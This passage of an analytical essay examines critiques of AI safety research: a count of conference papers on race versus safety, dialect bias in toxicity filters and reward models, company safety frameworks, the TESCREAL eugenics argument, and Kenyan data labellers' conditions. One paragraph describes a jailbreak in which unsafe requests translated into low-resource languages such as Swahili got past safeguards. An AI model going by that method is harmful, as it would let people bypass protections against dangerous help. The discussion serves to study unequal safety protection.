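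In a conversation with McKittrick, Wynter applies the argument to climate change. A 2007 report in *Time* magazine had attributed global warming to human activities. Wynter objected that the Masai had nothing to do with it, and blamed the Western middle classes and the people elsewhere who had adopted their way of life. This is a little unfair to the report, because climate scientists say "human" to rule out natural causes, not to blame everyone equally. But attributing the problem to humanity in general can still imply that no particular group has to change.

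Silva and Oduro raise a similar problem about AI by asking whom people have in mind when they warn of a threat to humanity. The answer affects whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. On the usual view, an engineered pandemic is a catastrophe, while a health algorithm that refers too few Black patients for care is merely biased, even if the missed treatment shortens many lives. They argue that anti-Blackness is itself catastrophic, because it served to justify slavery and colonialism and because Western society still accepts Black deaths. In a separate argument, they trace the field's ideas to eugenics.

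Few safety researchers would deny that slavery was a catastrophe. It is harder to say how much AI adds to its legacy. Biased hiring tools and health algorithms might together do enormous harm, like the accumulative risks that some labour critics describe, but Silva and Oduro don't estimate the total. They show that harm to one group can be catastrophic, and leave open whether the racial harm that AI does is on that scale.

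### How Silva and Oduro counted papers

Silva and Oduro then tested whether published research fits Wynter's account. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four machine-learning conferences supplied 76.5% of the papers, three conferences on language technology 21.1%, and three on ethics and society 2.5%.

A language model then sorted every paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or everything else. Its instructions were to keep uncertain papers as ethics or safety, because a later step could remove papers kept by mistake but couldn't recover lost ones. This left 5,202 ethics candidates and 3,172 safety candidates.

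In the second stage, a related model reread the candidate papers with a much longer set of instructions. It dropped papers that treated ethics or safety as a side issue, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. It also recorded each paper's methods and evidence, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people, and how it treated race. Silva and Oduro call a paper race-focused if race is a central or substantial topic, rather than just one attribute in a dataset.

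They set out three expectations based on Wynter's argument and said what would refute each one.

| Question | Expectation | What would refute it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where does research on racial harm appear? | Away from the conferences that publish safety research | A rise at machine-learning and language conferences alongside safety | The three ethics conferences published 55% of race-focused papers |
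| What evidence do safety researchers use? | Measurements of models | Use of participants, deployed systems and audits at rates near those in ethics | Each appeared in about 1% of safety papers or fewer, against 5–10% of ethics papers |
| What words do abstracts use for racial harm? | The vocabulary of ethics, even when a safety method causes the harm | Descriptions of the harm in safety terms | Only 3 of 254 race-focused abstracts used safety terms |

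Silva and Oduro conclude that all three expectations held. They stated what would refute them, which makes the study easier to judge, but they didn't say how large a rise, or how near a rate, would have been enough. Race-focused ethics papers increased from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, a small rise even as a share of all accepted papers. Safety papers increased from 34 to 1,282 over the same years, so the claim that race research did not keep pace with safety research looks sound.

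Silva and Oduro checked the labels by running a second language model, from a different family, on samples of the papers. Two models that almost always answer "no" will often agree by chance, so the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.91 for whether an abstract names Black communities and 0.70 for whether it mentions harm to people. It was only 0.46 for whether ethics or safety is a main concern of the paper, so the totals for each field are less certain than the findings about race.

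One author also reviewed all 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's model on 96 of them. The study's model made four errors about Black communities, and each time it missed a relevant paper, so the number of such papers is a minimum. Nobody reviewed the labels on which both models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared remain in the results.

### What the counts can support

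Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race, 6 of them only as a dataset attribute. One of the other two presents a method for interpreting image generators and uses it to analyse bias. The other draws on Indigenous thought to discuss how people might control a very advanced AI. No safety paper names Black or African-diaspora communities, while 77 ethics papers do.

About 6% of the ethics papers (252 of 4,226) are race-focused, but only 2 of the 2,182 safety papers are. If the ethics papers' rate is used as a rough benchmark, about 130 safety papers would be race-focused, and chance can't explain so large a gap.

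The definitions explain some of it, though, because they put most research on bias under ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that it is "partly true by construction" that race research falls there. They also compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted many of the same papers. Only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. Silva and Oduro put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning, where they did not look for race.

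A fairer comparison uses only the safety papers that test models for general harmfulness, a category that explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs. Race is not a central or substantial topic in any of its 91 papers. If race were as common a topic there as in the ethics papers, there would be about five such papers, and the chance of finding none would be less than half a percent. The sorting rules may have removed a few papers from this category too, but this result is better evidence of neglect than the gap between 130 and 2.

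The count covers only abstracts. A 200-word abstract for a test with a dozen categories of harm, including racism, may well not mention race. The count is therefore limited as a measure of the content of safety research, though it does show what researchers choose to emphasise. Like other conference counts, it also misses work outside the main conference programmes.

The figures on harm to people should be read with more caution. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety abstracts mention such harm, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. But their rules didn't count a mention of catastrophic risk or "harmful content" on its own, so an abstract that warned only of AI killing everyone could count as not mentioning harm to people. Counting such warnings would probably shrink the gap, although 37% of safety abstracts don't present any harm.

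Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake". This is hard to show from their data. If safety researchers were mainly protecting Wynter's "Man" from the disasters that could reach him, we would expect plenty of research on those disasters, but only 28 of the safety papers deal directly with the gravest risks, which Silva and Oduro find surprising. They also did not count how many safety abstracts name women, children or any other group, so it is unclear whether the papers omit Black people in particular or people in general.

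A follower of Wynter could answer that writers can assume "Man" without naming him. Researchers who write about "users" or "humans" without further description may be picturing a specific kind of person, and the racial make-up of the field could affect whom they picture. But engineers who were thinking only about models would write the same abstracts, so the wording is weak evidence either way. A better test is whether methods designed for an unspecified user work equally well for everyone.

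### Safety filters and African American English

Companies use automated classifiers to find abusive language in online posts, training data and chatbots' answers. Many of these classifiers work badly on African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English.

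The problem begins with the people who label example tweets as offensive or harmless, some of whom mistake features of African American English for rudeness. The classifier learns the same association and applies it to new tweets. When Sap and colleagues told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Sap and colleagues later found that labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

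The HateCheck test suite shows a related failure. It pairs sentences that use the same slur, one as an attack and the other to express solidarity within the targeted group. Four systems labelled most of the friendly sentences hateful, with accuracies between about 18% and 40%, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few reclaimed slurs. If so, collecting better data could fix much of the problem.

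Sabadin and colleagues argue that when systems judge messages by their vocabulary, they silence some people and fail to protect others, often in the same communities. They tested five systems in eleven languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. But the tests compared languages rather than dialects of English, and only one system had its highest rates of both errors, flagging harmless messages and missing harmful ones, in the same language. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a vendor that may benefit if existing systems look bad.

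The best-known studies of dialect bias are several years old, but the problem has also appeared in newer methods. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports biases against African American Language in reward models, which score a language model's answers during alignment training. If a reward model scores text in the dialect lower, the training could teach the language model to avoid the dialect.

These cases matter because the safety method itself causes the harm. Silva and Oduro list papers, drawn from six conference meetings, that found racial harm from toxicity classifiers, attempts to make models less toxic, or alignment training. All the papers present the harm as an ethics problem. Four of the six meetings were mainstream ones where safety researchers also publish, so those researchers had easy access to the findings.

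Silva and Oduro's sorting rules can't explain this away. A drug company has to test its drug for side effects as well as effectiveness, and the same standard seems reasonable for a safety filter. A paper that reports how much abuse a filter blocks, but not how many ordinary posts by Black users it blocks, leaves out part of the result. One can accept that criticism without accepting Wynter's history of "Man" or the claim that safety researchers value Black lives less.

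Unequal treatment of languages can also contribute to catastrophic risk. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into languages with little training data. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Bengio and colleagues give a Swahili request for bomb-making instructions as an example of a jailbreak, but add that many current models resist most such methods. Safety researchers therefore have good reason to care about safeguards in languages such as Swahili, even if their only aim is to prevent an attack on English speakers.

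But people who speak these languages also need protection themselves. Sabadin and colleagues also describe work by Deng and colleagues, who found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages, even when users weren't trying to provoke them. *AfriGuard* (2026), published after the period Silva and Oduro studied, treats safety in African languages as a problem in its own right. It reports that answers in these languages are more often both unsafe and badly written than answers in English. A garbled answer can look like a refusal, so a test that only counts refusals may make a model seem safer than it is. Language is not the same as race, but this work shows that safety researchers can study unequal protection without changing fields.

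### Discrimination in company safety frameworks

A company's own safety framework might stop it from releasing a model, which a conference paper can't do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published such a framework by March 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now refers to these frameworks.

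If tests show that a model could give serious help with a chemical weapon, for example, a typical framework requires the developer to add protections or hold the model back. Silva and Oduro point out that most frameworks have no such threshold for discrimination in employment, housing or the criminal legal system.

One practical argument for this omission is that whether a model discriminates depends heavily on how customers use it, and a developer can't test every use. Still, a developer could have its model score pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of the applicant's race, and decide in advance how large a difference in scores it would accept.

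Nvidia and Cohere are the exceptions, but their frameworks do less about discrimination than one might expect. Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) requires an independent committee, such as the company's ethics committee, to review every model in the top risk category. The risk category triggers the review, not evidence of discrimination. Nvidia also said in the document that it was not then developing frontier models.

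Nvidia scores each hazard from 1 to 64 with this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Suppose a hazard gets the maximum of 4 for frequency and 2 for each of the other measures, for a total score of 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. If the same hazard builds up gradually, its score for speed of onset drops from 2 to 0.5 and the total falls to 40. Discrimination by a hiring tool usually builds up gradually, one rejected applicant at a time, so the formula tends to rank it below an otherwise similar sudden disaster. The formula also has no term for the number of victims, so it is a strange way to measure catastrophes too.

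Cohere, which sells models to businesses, gives discrimination more attention in its framework (Cohere, 2025). For a tool that summarises CVs for hiring managers, the framework rates discriminatory outcomes as high in both likelihood and severity. It also recognises that excessive caution can be harmful, for example if a model refuses to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones. But Cohere considers a new model ready for release if it shows no significant decline from earlier versions, so a model as biased as the last one could pass its bias test.

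Cohere also differs from most developers in how it treats catastrophic risk. It argues that research on dangers such as biological weapons is still immature, and it focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". That choice suits its business as well as its principles, because its customers can face legal claims over discriminatory hiring. A company can therefore give racial harm more weight for commercial reasons, without accepting anything that Wynter or Silva and Oduro say about humanity.

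### Extinction and the division of labour

The most direct reply to Silva and Oduro is that extinction would kill people of every race. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said the same year that being replaced by digital intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

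This reply is stronger than Silva and Oduro allow. A Black child would lose as much from human extinction as any other child, and research that prevented it would protect her even if no abstract mentioned Black people. Someone who believes the risk is high could prioritize it out of concern for Black people. But the argument depends on how likely extinction is and on whether the research makes it less likely. It also doesn't justify tolerating a biased safety filter that a company could fix now.

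Disasters that leave survivors rarely affect everyone equally. Sabadin and colleagues point to Myanmar, where an assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's systems failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia. In both cases the most exposed communities spoke languages that the systems served badly. Unequal moderation in a conflict can contribute to violence on a scale that safety researchers would call catastrophic, even though it sounds like a typical ethics topic.

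Another reply is that fields can study different problems without ranking them by importance. Studying cancer doesn't imply that heart disease is unimportant. Bengio and colleagues defend their narrower scope in this way, and note that the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park also recognised fairness and human rights.

Silva and Oduro's figures give this reply some support. Ethics researchers published 1,213 papers at the ten conferences in 2025, nearly as many as the 1,282 on safety. The share of papers on ethics stayed between 5% and 7% while safety research grew. A safety researcher could reasonably believe that others were already working on discrimination and were better qualified to do so.

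The critics answer that institutions don't treat the two kinds of work equally. Silva and Oduro argue that company frameworks determine which tests developers build, and that those tests influence which research gets funded and published. Their count of papers doesn't measure that influence, but the frameworks clearly place different obligations on companies for the two kinds of work. Rejected job applicants can still sue, as Mobley did, but only after the harm and only if they suspect software was involved.

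The same imbalance exists outside the companies. *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day* (Mollenkamp and Amistoso, 2026) contrasts leaders' debates about a future existential threat with the environmental threat that data centres already pose to many Black and Brown communities in the United States. A division of labour helps these communities only if somebody has both the job of reducing the harm and the power to do it.

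The division between ethics and safety work is harder to defend for safety filters. An ethics researcher can show that a filter blocks too many posts in African American English but usually can't retrain it, while the safety team that built it can.

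## The argument that the field inherits ideas from eugenics

Silva and Oduro trace AI safety to eugenics, relying on a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Eugenicists tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenic ideas survive in the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system that could do almost any mental task. They apply the argument to many people who fear AGI as well as to those who want it.

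The paper "The TESCREAL bundle" takes its name from the initials of seven movements. Torres has first-hand knowledge of some of them, having identified as a longtermist until about 2019.

| Movement | Central idea | Prominent figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman", with much longer lives and greater abilities | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
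| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon overtake people and transform the world | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Future minds, many of them digital, should spread through space and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and many members conclude that AI matters most | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
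| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | The far future matters enormously, because most people who will ever live may live then | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill |

Even the definition of longtermism is contested. Globaia's guide to the paper describes it as the view that shaping the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today. Brennan's critical essay, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls it the belief that long-term effects are one of the most important considerations in ethics. Many people who worry about climate change would accept Brennan's definition but reject Globaia's.

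### From Galton to AGI

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton, after Darwin. Its followers wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Individuals would choose these improvements rather than have the state impose them.

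Julian Huxley connects the two. He was a British biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The first organised transhumanist movement came about thirty years later, when Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1988. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Yudkowsky then founded the Singularity Institute and hired Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel had got it from Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. Yudkowsky also co-founded a conference, the Singularity Summit, through which DeepMind obtained early funding from the investor Peter Thiel, according to Torres in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*

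The later part of this history is more convincing because it involves people who knew and hired each other. The link from Huxley to the Extropians seems to consist mostly of a shared word and a shared ambition. *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry by Torres, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as a second root, so eugenics is not the only root even in Torres's account.

To get from this history to a criticism of safety research, a critic needs four claims:

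1. The movements share people, money and ideas.
2. They rank beings by intelligence.
3. That ranking comes from eugenics.
4. It biases which harms safety researchers take seriously.

Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the people trying to build AGI. In their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they trace the values behind "much of this goal" to Anglo-American eugenics. They bring in safety by arguing that companies can call themselves guardians of humanity's future while selling unsafe products and gathering power.

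Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. They argue that nobody can design a full set of tests for a system meant to do everything, so they want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems", which engineers can test because their purpose is defined.

### People who share a past and disagree about the future

The overlap among leading figures is hard to dispute. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Elon Musk has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Jaiswal reports Gebru and Torres's estimate that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

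Brennan objects that the TESCREAL label covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky believes that AGI built with today's understanding would wipe out humanity, so he wants an indefinite pause. Marc Andreessen, another supposed TESCREAList, thinks people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of those it could have saved. Brennan admits that the two men share some unusual assumptions, such as the belief that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars, but Republicans and Democrats would also look much the same to a medieval peasant. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, though an effective altruist can easily fear advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

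Torres attributes the quarrels to "the narcissism of small differences". On this account, Yudkowsky also wants superintelligence once somebody has solved alignment, and disagrees with the enthusiasts only about when and how to build it. Torres quotes him saying that he would trade all of humanity for "god-like things" if that were the only way to get them and it were reliable. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes have suggested that the broader argument is a conspiracy theory. Torres replies that it is a descriptive claim about which ideologies produced the race to build superintelligence, and that Sennesh and Hughes wrote before the paper came out.

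This may be a fair answer about Yudkowsky, but it hardly addresses the field as a whole. Torres has also changed the test for who counts as a TESCREAList. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, June 2023) applies the term to anyone linked to more than one of the movements. Torres's later test is whether a person thinks we ought to create a posthuman species, and some effective altruists fail it. A researcher might read Rationalist blogs, give to an effective altruist malaria charity, and test whether models can help make pathogens because she wants to prevent a pandemic. She would count under the 2023 definition but not the later one.

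Torres also writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader guessed that the figure was below 20% even among employees of technology companies. Neither had survey data. Gebru and Torres don't need such data for their main claim, because they say only that these ideologies drive the race to AGI, and they accept that many participants don't share them. But that means nobody can infer an individual safety researcher's beliefs from the history of the movements.

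### Bostrom's email and his apology

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that "Blacks are more stupid than whites", adding that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He explained that he thought Black people probably had a lower average IQ, denied disliking them, and used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear his claim. Torres found the email in 2022 and writes in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* that a participant in the thread confirmed it was real. Torres had also asked one of Bostrom's colleagues about it, who apparently warned Bostrom.

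Bostrom then released the email himself, on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he wrote "I completely repudiate this disgusting email" and said that it did not accurately represent his views, then or now. He called it deeply unfair that unequal education, nutrition and healthcare lead to differences in cognitive capacity. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his area of expertise, and left the debate to others. He denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", though he favoured wide parental choice about genetic screening and some forms of enhancement.

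Torres thought it obvious that Bostrom had apologised for the slur but still held the belief. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* quotes the sociologist Linsey McGoey, who wrote that the main problem was "not his writing style but the worldview underlying it". Effective altruists disagreed. A post on their forum, *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, called the apology terribly written and more like damage control. In the discussion of *A Personal Response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a Black Nigerian commenter living in Britain thought slightly better of Bostrom for not pretending to hold more acceptable views. Oxford University investigated and told Bostrom in August 2023, "we do not consider you to be a racist". It also judged his apology sincere.

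His institute closed in April 2024, but the email can't be the whole reason. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* reported that his faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, before the email surfaced.

Bostrom's email shows what one very influential founder was willing to say at 23, but it is poor evidence about the thousands of people who now work in the field, most of whom had nothing to do with a 1990s mailing list. His published papers matter more, because later researchers read them and built on them.

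### Ranking by intelligence

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks helped launch the field's central concept. Among the risks it listed was "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". The word "dysgenic" comes from eugenics, and Torres points out that fears of this kind motivated forced sterilisation, including that of about 20,000 people in California between 1909 and 1979. Bostrom played down the danger in the same passage, noting that IQ scores had been rising and that human evolution is probably too slow for the effect to matter. But he and a colleague repeated the claim about intelligence and fertility in 2017, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores of Black and white Americans.

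The link between IQ and research priorities is more direct in PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), a measure that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people in the movement. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a candidate with an average IQ of 100 would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them. People also gained points for working on AI and lost them for working on poverty or climate change. This was a trial at one organisation, and there is no evidence that it decided which research went ahead. But it does show that somebody at the centre of the movement thought it reasonable to score people on both their IQ and the cause they worked on.

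Valuing clever recruits, as hedge funds do, is different from thinking that clever people's lives are worth more. Eugenicists believed that they were, and used that belief to decide who should have children. A safety researcher who measures whether a model can break into a server is also measuring ability, but makes no judgement of worth.

The fear of AGI is hard to reconcile with ranking beings by intelligence. If greater intelligence meant greater worth, a more intelligent machine that replaced us would be an improvement. Torres describes enthusiasts who do think so and would welcome AI as a "worthy successor" to humanity. The charge of inheriting eugenic ideas fits them far better than it fits the safety researchers who want to stop them. Yudkowsky's remark about sacrificing humanity is more troubling, but he was talking about superintelligences that "still care about each other" and have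 fun, so intelligence alone wasn't enough for him.

### What descent from eugenics can establish

Eugenicists helped develop IQ tests and used them to exclude people, but much else has a similar ancestry. *From eugenics to scientific racism* lists John Maynard Keynes, the socialist biologist J. B. S. Haldane and William Beveridge, the architect of Britain's welfare state, among the supporters of eugenics. The Conversation's *Progressive eugenics is hardly history* describes Galton's vision as arguably the foundation of much social research today. Yet hardly anyone concludes that sickness benefits or social surveys advance eugenics. A critic has to show, with evidence from the present, that the objectionable part survived.

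The argument also depends on what "eugenics" means. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", a term that covers enhancements people choose for themselves. Bostrom notes that bioethicists sometimes use "eugenics" broadly enough to include genetic screening by parents undergoing IVF, an established practice in the United States and Britain. In that sense transhumanism is plainly a kind of eugenics, but so is the work of many fertility clinics, and the word loses most of its force as an accusation. If the word means coercion and racial hierarchy, the accusation is very serious, but the evidence for it is thinner. The World Transhumanist Association's guide, mostly written by Bostrom, condemns the coercion in the old eugenics programmes and says that transhumanists "strongly reject the racialist and classist assumptions" behind them. Torres considers this a pose, largely because of the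 email and the remarks about fertility.

Fear of intelligent machines also has a separate history in computer science. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want, which is close to a modern statement of the alignment problem. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, described in 1965 how a machine that could design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and Bostrom later took up Good's idea, which connects the two histories, but a computer scientist could arrive at the same worry through Turing, Wiener and Good without encountering Extropian ideas.

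*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, in turn traces almost everything that Gebru and Torres say about the bundle to theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if that is right, it doesn't make Gebru and Torres wrong, just as Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society doesn't make Yudkowsky wrong.

### From ideas to priorities

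Critics also have to explain how ideas inherited from eugenics affect which harms researchers study. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the dispute, reports the accusation that a focus on existential risk comes from not caring about harms to minorities. The critics it quotes say elites are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

Longtermist arithmetic offers a more precise mechanism. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by just one in 10⁴⁰. Its expected benefit is

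10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives,

which is more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Next to figures like these, any harm that leaves humanity's future intact looks trivial, including slavery. Torres is right to find that alarming. But the calculation contains no ranking by intelligence. It counts every future person equally, so it could lead researchers to neglect racial harm even if eugenics had never existed.

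Brennan doubts that many people act on such calculations. Longtermist philosophers mostly treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve, and large effective altruist funders support help for people alive now as well as work on the far future. People who fear advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts and that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it."

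That goes too far for tiny probabilities, where the argument depends almost entirely on the philosophy, but it seems right for the probabilities that worried researchers usually give. Christiano, for example, put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at 10–20%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would mean 0.8 to 1.6 billion expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Anyone who believes the estimate has reason enough to put preventing extinction first, even without counting digital descendants. A sceptic can still reasonably ask why so many people in these overlapping communities believe it.

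### Blind spots and eugenic aims

The modest version of Gebru and Torres's argument is that this history helps explain what the field overlooks. Its founders came from a few communities preoccupied with intelligence and the far future, so they were unlikely to ask how a safety filter treats Black users. I find this plausible, but ordinary engineering training could have had the same effect. Silva and Oduro's collection could help test this, because it also contains papers on reliability and general machine learning, in which they didn't look for race. If those papers neglect race as much as the safety papers do, the seven movements explain little. If the safety papers clearly neglect it more, researchers could then compare authors who came to the field through Rationalism or effective altruism with those who came through computer science departments. Records of rejected grant proposals would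 also help.

Torres has also made the much bolder claim that longtermism is "eugenics on steroids". If powerful people carried out its programme, Torres argues, the result would be "more or less indistinguishable" from what the old eugenicists wanted, with white supremacy more entrenched than ever. This prediction about a political programme doesn't show that present safety research advances eugenic aims. To support that claim, a critic would need to find safety projects that, for example, promote selective reproduction or train models to give less weight to the values of supposedly less intelligent groups.

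The closest link to eugenics in Torres's evidence is a 2014 paper in which Bostrom argues that repeated embryo selection could raise IQ by up to 130 points. The paper is about human genetics and has little in common with the interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training that fill the field's conferences. Filters that wrongly flag African American English harm people whom eugenicists despised, but a labeller who mistakes a dialect for rudeness isn't pursuing a eugenic aim.

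## Data workers and displaced workers

Safety filters learn from examples that people have labelled, and labour critics argue that this labelling is badly paid and often distressing. They also say that AI threatens many other people's work and bargaining power, and that safety researchers neglect this threat. The two criticisms need separate evidence, because a company could treat its labellers well and still sell a product that puts thousands of translators out of work.

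### How labels and ratings train a model

Data work is the paid labelling, rating and filtering of text and images that companies use to train or test AI. To build a filter for abusive text, a company collects thousands of passages. Workers read each one and attach a label, such as "hate speech" or "harmless". The filter then estimates the probability that a passage is abusive, and a training program adjusts the filter's internal numbers to bring the estimate closer to the worker's label. After many repetitions, the filter can rate passages that nobody has labelled. The company still has to choose a cut-off, the probability above which a passage is blocked. A cut-off of 50% stops more abuse than one of 90%, but it also blocks more harmless text.

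Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which workers compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, takes more steps. A reward model learns from the workers' choices to give every answer a score. In the usual version, the chance that a worker prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives about a 73% chance that a worker prefers A. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the workers' choices. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Workers never see most of these answers, but their choices, including their mistakes, can affect how a chatbot replies to millions of people.

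### Labelling abuse for OpenAI

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) is a TIME investigation of the arrangement, based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, wrote fluently but was hard to sell because it also produced violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI wanted a filter that could catch such text before users saw it and help remove it from the training data of later models.

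About three dozen workers labelled tens of thousands of passages on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. The companies disputed several other parts of the workers' account.

| Subject | Workers and documents | Companies' reply |
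| --- | --- | --- |
| Take-home pay | About $1.32 to $2 an hour | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 an hour |
| Passages in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | Sama: 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and one worker said managers repeatedly refused individual sessions | Sama: individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |
| Responsibility | OpenAI hired Sama and supplied the text | OpenAI: Sama managed pay and mental health, and OpenAI set no productivity targets |

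A worker who labelled 250 passages a shift had about two minutes for each, and some passages were well over 1,000 words long. Sama's lower figure still allowed less than eight minutes per passage. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. The most junior labellers, whose work included reading about rape and murder, could take home less than that.

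OpenAI could have afforded higher wages for the labellers who worked on ChatGPT's filter. It paid Sama, their employer, $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors, as any outsourcing firm's fees must. The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, enough for 16,000 hours of work. An extra $3 an hour would have roughly tripled the junior labellers' pay and added $48,000 to the bill, plus taxes. About a year later, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

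Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI early, amid a dispute over images. In February 2022, it had started a pilot project to collect sexual and violent pictures for OpenAI, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the project began. OpenAI said it had never wanted such material and blamed a miscommunication. But managers told employees that Sama had cancelled the work because TIME had just exposed conditions among the Facebook moderators whom Sama also employed.

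Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, while others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they didn't want to expose staff to such content again, the staff answered that they had families to support. Higher pay, smaller quotas and counselling they could use would have helped them more than cancellation did.

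### Kenyan data work since 2023

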